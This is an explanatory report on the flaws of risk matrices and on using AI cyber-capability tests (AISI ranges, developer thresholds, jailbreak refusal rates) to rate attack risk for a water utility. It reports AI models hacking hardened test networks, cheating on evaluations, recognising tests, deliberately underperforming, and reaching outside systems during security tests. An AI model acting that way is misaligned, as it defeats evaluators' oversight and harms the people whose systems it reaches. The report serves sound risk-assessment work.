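The best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), examines mathematically how well matrices rank risks by probability times impact. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. NIST's "moderate" category runs from 21 to 79 points out of 100. If the points are read as fractions, the cell for moderate likelihood and moderate impact covers products from 0.04 (0.21 × 0.21) to 0.62 (0.79 × 0.79).

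A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into five equal categories, and the organisation scores each risk by multiplying its two category numbers.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.39 (category 2) | 0.41 (category 3) |
| Impact | 0.39 (category 2) | 0.21 (category 2) |
| Score | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Expected loss | 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.152 | 0.41 × 0.21 = 0.086 |

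B gets the higher score, although A's expected loss is 77% greater. This happens because A is just below the upper limits of its categories and B is just above the lower limits of its categories. A's cell covers expected losses from 0.04 to 0.16, and B's covers 0.08 to 0.24. The ranges overlap between 0.08 and 0.16, so the matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order when both fall there.

Multiplying category numbers adds another error, because the numbers are only ranks. A 4 is higher than a 2, but not necessarily twice as high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists such arithmetic among 24 problems with matrices. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, found an example in guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, where the scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

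Adding the ranks would make more sense than multiplying them on a scale like the British register's, where each step is roughly a fivefold increase in likelihood or deaths. An 11% chance of 19 deaths, a 2.2% chance of 90 and a 0.45% chance of 450 all come to about two expected deaths. Their ranks add up to 6 in each case (4 + 2, 3 + 3 and 2 + 4), but multiply to 8, 9 and 8.

Averaging ranks can also understate likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that some sensitive risks share one position on the British matrix, at the average of their scores. If one risk has a likelihood of 0.5% (score 2) and another 15% (score 4), their average score is 3, which stands for 1–5%. But a score of 4 fits both the average of the two probabilities (7.75%) and the chance that at least one of the risks happens (about 15%, if they are independent).

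The errors are worst when likelier events tend to be milder. Take a two-by-two matrix that divides low from high at 0.5, and a set of risks whose likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and an impact of 0.40 is low on both axes, so it gets the lowest rating, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is high on one axis, so it gets a medium rating, but its expected loss is only 0.065. In this set, every risk rated medium has a lower expected loss than every risk with the lowest rating, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix does. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The water utility's list has the same general pattern, since its most probable scenario does the least harm.

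### When the colours can be trusted

Cox also worked out the conditions a matrix must meet for its colours to agree with expected loss. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post that explains the proof, gives three conditions for a matrix coloured green, yellow and red.

1. Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell.
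2. Betweenness: a risk whose likelihood and impact both rise gradually can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
3. Consistent colouring: a cell is green if it holds risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in red cells. The reverse applies to red.

The first condition rules out many designs. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher likelihood must be offset by a lower impact. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a curve through that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it, so some green risks would be greater than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge, and the matrix needs at least three colours. Red also can't appear in the lowest likelihood row or the lowest impact column, because every cell there includes risks close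 to zero.

Together, the three conditions require every cell in the bottom row and left column to be green, and allow no red in the next row or column. A three-by-three matrix in three colours therefore has only one valid colouring, with a single red cell in the top-right corner.

This result is troubling for infrastructure because a green bottom row gives the rarest catastrophes the same colour as rare nuisances. NIST's matrix instead rates very unlikely events "low" rather than "very low" when their impact is high. That may be sensible for a utility that fears one city-wide failure more than many small ones with the same expected loss, but the labels can then no longer be read as a ranking by expected loss.

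Meeting the conditions wouldn't prevent every reversal, because they don't govern how yellow compares with red or green. NIST's matrix easily meets the first condition if we read its points as fractions, since the smallest "very high" risk is 0.77 and the largest "very low" one is 0.04. Yet it rates a risk with a likelihood of 0.20 and an impact of 0.95 as "low", and one with 0.21 on both axes as "moderate", even though the second has less than a quarter of the expected loss. In NIST's defence, it explains in a footnote that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, not statistical probabilities.

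### What people mean by "unlikely"

Many matrices have words on their axes, and people disagree about what the words mean. Some of the best evidence comes from climate science, where the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities.

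| | Words alone in the text | Words with numerical ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate for "unlikely" | 33% | 24% |
| Median estimate for "very unlikely" | 33% | 17% |
| Estimates outside the IPCC's range | 53% | 41% |

About half of the people who saw only words could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The table helped only a little, as 14% of answers fell entirely within the official ranges with it and 6% without it. If an organisation defines "unlikely" in an appendix, few readers are likely to apply the definition.

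The finding holds well beyond one American university. In a study of 24 countries and 17 languages, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that readers consistently took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Part of the problem is how the IPCC defines its terms. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) reports that the official ranges matched 26% of British and Australian readers' estimates, while ranges based on Americans' everyday use of the words matched around 40%. These readers were members of the public reading about the climate, and trained assessors may do better.

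Official labels for the same likelihood can conflict. The 2025 British register calls a likelihood of 5–25% "highly unlikely", a term from a scale that intelligence analysts use, while the UK government's 2026 guide calls it "high". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* uses the register's label, describing a cyber attack on water infrastructure, rated at 5–25%, as "highly unlikely". *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, an institute for business continuity professionals, describes the failure of water infrastructure, rated in the same band, as having "a high likelihood of occurring", which matches the guide's label.

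Cox warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk because a matrix requires so much judgement. This warning is not based on a measured rate of disagreement. The closest measurement is the Inspector General's test of CVSS, in which specialists seldom gave identical answers, but CVSS is a different scale, so the test can't be used to estimate the rate for matrices.

Assessors may also avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If scores on both axes followed this pattern independently, 56% of risks would fall into four of the matrix's 25 cells.

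### What AI and infrastructure add

Assessors have almost no record to use when choosing a likelihood row for a newly trained model. Suppose the utility has run its retrained forecast for three months without a serious error. Even if such errors happened 12 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in three months. NIST's scale for accidents rates 10 to 100 events a year as "high" and fewer than one in ten years as "very low". At 95% confidence, the three clean months therefore rule out only "very high". Twenty clean years for an old relay would rule out anything more frequent than about once in seven years. Sector-wide assessments in the United States have also lacked likelihoods.

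British officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They leave AI itself off the matrix. The 2025 register classes AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage continuously, and describes probabilistic assessment as less effective for such risks. Under the 2026 guide, officials responsible for the risk of a sudden event, such as a cyber attack, must show how AI affects that risk. AI therefore affects the matrix only by changing the position of other risks.

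The impact axis works poorly for infrastructure because its top category has no upper limit. If a company's top category starts at $10 million, losses of $10 million and $10 billion get the same rating. A longer scale only raises the level at which this happens. Britain's top category starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a pandemic that makes half the population ill can share a cell with a failure of the water supply.

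A matrix also places each risk separately, even when several have the same cause. If 100 utilities rent the same forecasting model, each can correctly rate its own failure as unlikely, but the shared model makes a year with ten or more failures thousands of times more likely than separate models would.

Attackers respond to defences, so lowering one risk can raise another. If the utility requires an engineer to approve every work order, the forged-ticket scenario moves down the matrix. An attacker who learns of the approval step may steal a supervisor's login instead. Unless the assessor also re-rates the stolen-login scenario, the matrix will not show that it has become more likely.

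Ratings of learned components also stop being valid when the supplier replaces the model. The assessor can write the model's version beside each rating and treat the rating as blank once the version changes. This won't work if the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, so the contract has to require notice of updates.

### Moving the demand forecast from low to high

Different reasonable choices can lead to different risk ratings, as with the demand forecast that drives the utility's pump schedule. In NIST's method, the assessor first judges how often an event happens and how likely it is to cause harm when it does. A table combines these judgements into an overall likelihood, which determines the row of the matrix. In this example, the event is the hilltop district losing pressure because the forecast was too low, so harm is almost certain once it happens.

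| Assessor's reasoning | Likelihood of the event | Overall likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens once in five years, and 2.5% of customers lose water for two hours | Low | Moderate | Low | **Low** |
| The same, but untreated ground water could get into the pipes and make people ill | Low | Moderate | Moderate | **Moderate** |
| In addition, a new bottling plant means that it now happens once or twice a year | Moderate | High | Moderate | **Moderate** |
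| In addition, the district has a dialysis clinic, so somebody could die | Moderate | High | High | **High** |

All four ratings fit NIST's definitions. A moderate impact can include significant harm to people, short of death or life-threatening injury, and a high impact can include deaths. The bottling plant makes the event at least five times as frequent, but the rating stays the same.

NIST's way of combining likelihoods also gives a moderate overall likelihood to an event that has a low likelihood of happening but is almost certain to do harm if it does. This is odd, because an event can't do harm more often than it happens. An assessor who kept the event's own likelihood category instead would rate the same four lines low, low, moderate and moderate.

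### Which faults can be repaired

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, arguing that they keep workshops on track, focus decision-makers on the biggest risks and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. The forecast example supports the last point, because a utility that had never asked who lives on the hill would learn more from arguing about the dialysis clinic than from the word "high". A matrix also needs little data, which matters to a utility with two engineers and no record of attacks.

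In a reply to the critics, Talbot adds that there is little research on these benefits and that many highly successful organisations use matrices. The first point is fair, but it also means that the benefits remain largely unproven. The second is weak evidence, because unsuccessful organisations may use matrices just as often. Talbot agrees that multiplying likelihood by consequence on a matrix sets it up to fail, but rightly considers this easy to fix, since an organisation can stop multiplying them.

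Numerical ranges reduce misreading but do not eliminate it, since 41% of estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. Narrower ranges work better where the evidence justifies them. When Budescu and colleagues replaced the IPCC's wide ranges with narrow ones, the share of answers within the official limits rose from 22% to 39%. The British register also shows uncertainty with lines extending from each risk's position. For the newly retrained forecast, such a line would cover most of the likelihood axis, so managers could see how uncertain the likelihood is.

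Scales whose steps are fixed multiples make the ranking more reliable. On a grid where each step is a fivefold increase, each cell covers a 25-fold range of expected loss. If every category has an upper and a lower limit, one risk is certain to be at least as large as another when the sum of its two ranks is at least two higher. For two cells picked at random, the sums differ by at least two 61% of the time. This is far higher than Cox's figure of under 10%, although the two figures rest on different assumptions about how risks are spread.

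A matrix can still rank the smaller of two risks higher when they fall just either side of a category boundary. On the British scale, counting only deaths, a 4.9% chance of 195 deaths ranks 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while a 5.1% chance of 41 deaths ranks 4 and 3. The second risk looks worse but has less than a quarter of the expected deaths (2.1 against 9.6). Frequent mild events and rare severe ones also tend to have similar rank totals, so a better scale helps least in comparing these two kinds of event, which is the comparison infrastructure operators find hardest.

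Whatever its categories, a risk matrix doesn't show which risks share a cause or what a repair would achieve for its cost. Cox concludes that the categories can't support an effective allocation of resources. Suppose the utility can afford either a $40,000 float switch that almost eliminates a moderate risk or a $400,000 project that slightly reduces a high one. A manager who starts with the risks in the red cells will choose the project.

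The utility can still use a matrix to set aside clearly minor risks first. Any risk that is near a boundary, in the top impact category or dependent on a shared supplier needs a numerical estimate. For attacks, that estimate depends heavily on what attackers can do with current AI.

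## Judging attackers' abilities from tests of AI models

Few utilities can test attackers' AI themselves, so most depend on results from AI developers, government institutes and security companies. Developers run most of these tests to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. An assessor has to use the results for a different purpose, to estimate how likely an attack on a pumping station is.

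### The thresholds developers set

Developers set out their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had none and listed cyber operations only as an area to investigate.

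| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
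| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release, and tighter security for the model's weights |

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such a decision. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Because this standard does not require proof that a model has such capabilities, doubt about the evidence leads to more safeguards.

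One of those safeguards was training Astra to refuse more requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had the same independent chance of working, someone who tried five would get through at least once 36% of the time with Astra (1 − 0.915⁵) and 93% of the time with the older model. This is a large improvement, but refusal training alone is not enough to stop a persistent user. OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

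A Critical rating doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market, because the framework's halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November.

Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a statement of risk, because expected harm depends on who would use the model as well as on what it can do. A test score can't determine expected harm, so the company also sets lower "alert thresholds" on the tests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyber uplift in 2025, which led to more frequent testing. A developer may also act without a formal threshold, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability.

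These frameworks address catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Five hours without water in a city of 200,000 would fall far below that, so a model could make the water utility's worst scenario much more likely without reaching any threshold.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must follow this framework, summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

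The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. But a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that does the same damage might fall outside the definition if a person directs the model at every step.

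In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists attacks on critical infrastructure among the risks to assess. Developers who follow it have to define their own risk tiers, put as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a number, a score or a risk matrix, though a matrix used here has the same faults as any other risk matrix.

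Neither text specifies a test, a pass mark or a way to convert a test result into a probability, so two developers could rate equally capable models differently and both comply.

### Puzzles, real flaws and simulated networks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a string in a deliberately flawed system and the model has to retrieve it. These exercises are cheap to run, and their results are easy to compare over time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

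A model's score on a cyber test depends heavily on how attempts are counted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives credit for a puzzle if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) averages over single attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt would score 10% by AISI's rule and 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) by OpenAI's. OpenAI's rule suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but if the first failure would raise an alarm, AISI's is more suitable.

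A second type of test uses flaws from software in everyday use. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to exploit it, but doesn't have to find it. The test also switches off the standard protections that real systems have. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit the kind of attack the test asks for. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 42.4% for that model, which by that estimate is about two-thirds of the achievable maximum.

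A cyber range is a simulated network in which attacks can be tested safely. The model has to complete a chain of steps, usually starting with some access already. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, those rates would correspond to 96.3% and 98.4% reliability per step. That difference would be hard to notice on a set of puzzles, but over 32 steps it doubles the number of completed attacks.

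Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on full attack scenarios and on a test of their ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |

On a separate set of short, self-contained challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. An assessor who saw only that result would think the model had little room to improve, although it had failed every elite challenge. The difficulty labels also reflect what people find difficult, which may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

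### The Zero Energy result

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

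| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No person helped in any of the runs. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

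AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't estimate what someone could do with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra against a company that monitors its network.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate against Zero Energy is at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)). Because all twelve runs attacked that same network, they amount to a sample of one for estimating how often the model could break into hardened networks in general.

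AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which a model can reach by meeting either of two criteria. The first is finding unknown flaws in many real critical systems, which a test on a single simulated network can't show. The results are mainly relevant to the second, which is carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

The low cost may matter more to the water utility than the perfect score. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. Even if defenders stopped 98% of attempts, an attacker who tried 60 different organisations could expect about one success. Small utilities used to be protected partly because a skilled attacker's time was worth more elsewhere, and that protection weakens when each attempt costs so little.

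Some of the conditions that make the test unrealistic for a bank are quite realistic for a small operator. A utility with two engineers, unlike a bank, probably doesn't have people watching its network all night. A contractor's stolen login could also give a real attacker a head start. On the day AISI published, NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

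### Tests on power and water systems

Zero Energy simulates a company's office network. There is less evidence about the operational technology that runs pumps and breakers. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and that every other model had failed all ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

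The security company Frenos ran a much larger study, which tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. It included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates for complete plans:

| Models | Success rate |
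|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9–31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can also remove its safeguards. The foreign open-weight model scored above three frontier models, but if Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, and the gap between 36.2% and 31.9% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the best three frontier models and the others is much larger and can't be due to chance, so "frontier" is too broad a category for an assessor to use.

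The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a set objective, but they didn't carry out the plans. A plan that looks complete may fail against a particular utility's equipment, so 90% is not the chance of a successful attack. Frenos also withheld the models' names, so no one can compare the results with other tests or find out whether the best three models are publicly available. However, Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have raised the scores.

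### Errors in both directions

A model's test score can be too high if the answers were in its training data. Once a flaw is public, people publish fixes and explanations, which can end up in that data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in a browser component, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. The newer flaws might also be harder, so training data may not explain the whole 61-point drop. For an operator that patches promptly, the lower score is still the better guide, because any flaws left in its systems are likely to be recent.

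AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a loophole in the test gets credit for an attack it might not be able to carry out elsewhere. But the ability to find loopholes can also matter in a real network, where no rules forbid shortcuts, so testers have to read the records of each run to decide what a success means.

Cyber ranges have usually lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, as AISI acknowledges. A model that sets off many alerts before it finds a way in therefore gets the same score as one that sets off few, although defenders of a monitored network might stop the first model within minutes.

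Scores are too low when testers fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem known as poor elicitation. A model works through a harness, the software that passes it information, runs its commands and returns the results. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. According to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The first ranking had tested the models in a weak harness, and attackers can build a better one.

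Limits on computing power have a similar effect. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The later estimate was for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI has since found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

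A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Where OpenAI can't overcome a model's deliberate underperformance, its framework allows it to replace the measured score with a cautious upper bound.

Real targets may also be easier than the test. In the summer of 2026, models from four developers reached outside systems during security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Results from a hardened test range understate a model's chances against a network with such weaknesses.

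Sabin points out that an unsuccessful attack might still interrupt a service, because industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. A range would record such an attack as a failure even if it left the hilltop district without water.

### Why capability is not risk

Even a perfect test of an AI model would measure only part of the risk. The yearly chance of a successful attack depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how well their methods work against this utility's defences. The harm depends on what happens after an attack succeeds.

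The utility's list gives a 0.2% yearly chance that an attacker will lock the operators out of the controllers. Suppose this stands for one serious attempt every five years, with a 1% chance of success. If better AI raises the chance of success to 10%, the yearly figure rises to 2%. If AI only makes attempts cheaper, so that there are two a year and each still has a 1% chance, the figure also rises to 2%. Tests on a cyber range can detect the higher chance of success but not the increase in attempts.

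The defender controls other parts of the calculation. Taking the controllers off the public internet might bring the chance of success back to 1%. If staff could switch to manual operation in one hour instead of five, the expected harm would fall by 80%, regardless of the attacker's model's score.

Attackers' motives may change more slowly than their tools. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. A criminal group that wants ransom money, for example, has little reason to cause a flood. The intruder in Monterrey is a partial counterexample, perhaps because Claude had pointed out the link to the control systems.

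An assessor needs a probability model that includes each of these quantities to turn test scores into expected losses. Without one, the assessor can at least avoid moving a scenario up the risk matrix because of a single test result.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A model's practical effect can be hard to judge even with plenty of evidence, as with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it described a large improvement in finding and exploiting software flaws, and started Project Glasswing, a programme of more than $100 million to help selected organisations secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

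Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Testers disagreed partly because some had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Scores on several of the older tests were also nearly at the maximum, which hid the difference.

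The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching. May's figure is 3.6 times the average, so if the organisations were searching 3.6 times as hard, an older model might have found just as many.

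People who used Mythos Preview reported mixed results. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one low-severity flaw and four false alarms. They had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

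That could still have a large practical effect, because people have to check each report. If a team can check 20 reports a week, raising the share that describe real flaws from 20% to 80% increases the number of real flaws it confirms from 4 to 16, even if the model finds nothing that its predecessors missed. Attackers can benefit from this as well as defenders.

It remained unclear how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Quinn reported that AISI could not determine in April whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the odds that people had exaggerated its abilities at 50/50. By December, the Zero Energy result had shown that two newer models could defeat strong security controls, which answered part of AISI's question for those models. They had not been tested against people who were watching and responding.

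### What incident reports add

If AI were already making attacks much more successful, incident reports should eventually show it. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same on November 3, when the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that a surge was a real prospect (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

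These statements can all be true. The earlier ones concern attacks in general, and the last concerns attacks in which AI helped. If existing attackers switch to AI tools, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Many attackers were using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, so their results are weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do without its safeguards.

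Incident counts also depend on how often investigators recognise that attackers used AI. Suppose attackers use AI in 20 attacks a month and investigators recognise it in a quarter of them, so they report five. If investigators then learn what traces a popular tool leaves and recognise AI in three-quarters of the attacks, they report 15. AI-assisted attacks appear to have tripled, although there are still 20 a month. The NCSC had identified one predominant attack tool by November, so some of the rise it saw may have come from better recognition.

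Other biases lead to attacks being undercounted. Victims may keep quiet, and some never discover the intrusion. AI companies publish reports on misuse, but they can only see how people use models hosted on company servers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves the developer no record. The absence of a surge in reports is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, particularly for a model released only a few weeks earlier.

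### Why developers still use thresholds

Developers can check whether a model has reached a capability threshold before it has harmed anyone. Incident records cannot include attacks that used an unreleased model, and by the time there are enough incidents to analyse, millions of people may have access to the model. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information, but says that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened.

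Outsiders can also repeat the test, as AISI did. It would be much harder for them to check a developer's estimate of how many criminals will misuse a model and how much damage they will do. OpenAI's framework also has the advantage of a fixed baseline, because it compares the harm a model makes possible with the harm people could have caused using the tools available in, for example, 2021. Its ratings therefore don't fall as other AI improves, unlike those on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

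Thresholds are coarse, and models improve quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulation of a hardened company in every run. A developer that tests only at release can find that a model has passed a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready.

Safeguards on the leading models also protect a utility only until open-weight models catch up. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, and that the gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns that this finding doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jumps. But if the 4 to 7 month gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a model of similar ability between March and June 2027. That is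 a reasonable deadline for the water utility to take its controllers off the public internet.

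## Building a probability model of attacks

A probability model separately estimates how often somebody will break into the water utility's own network and what a break-in would cost, then combines the estimates. A test on a cyber range can't provide either estimate.

### Frequency times loss

The best-known method of this kind is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most mature earlier attempt to bring an insurer's style of calculation to cyber risk. The assessor estimates how often attackers will try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success would cost. (FAIR calls the chance of success "vulnerability", which elsewhere means a flaw in a product.) The first two figures multiplied together give the number of loss events a year, and multiplying that by the cost gives the expected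 annual loss.

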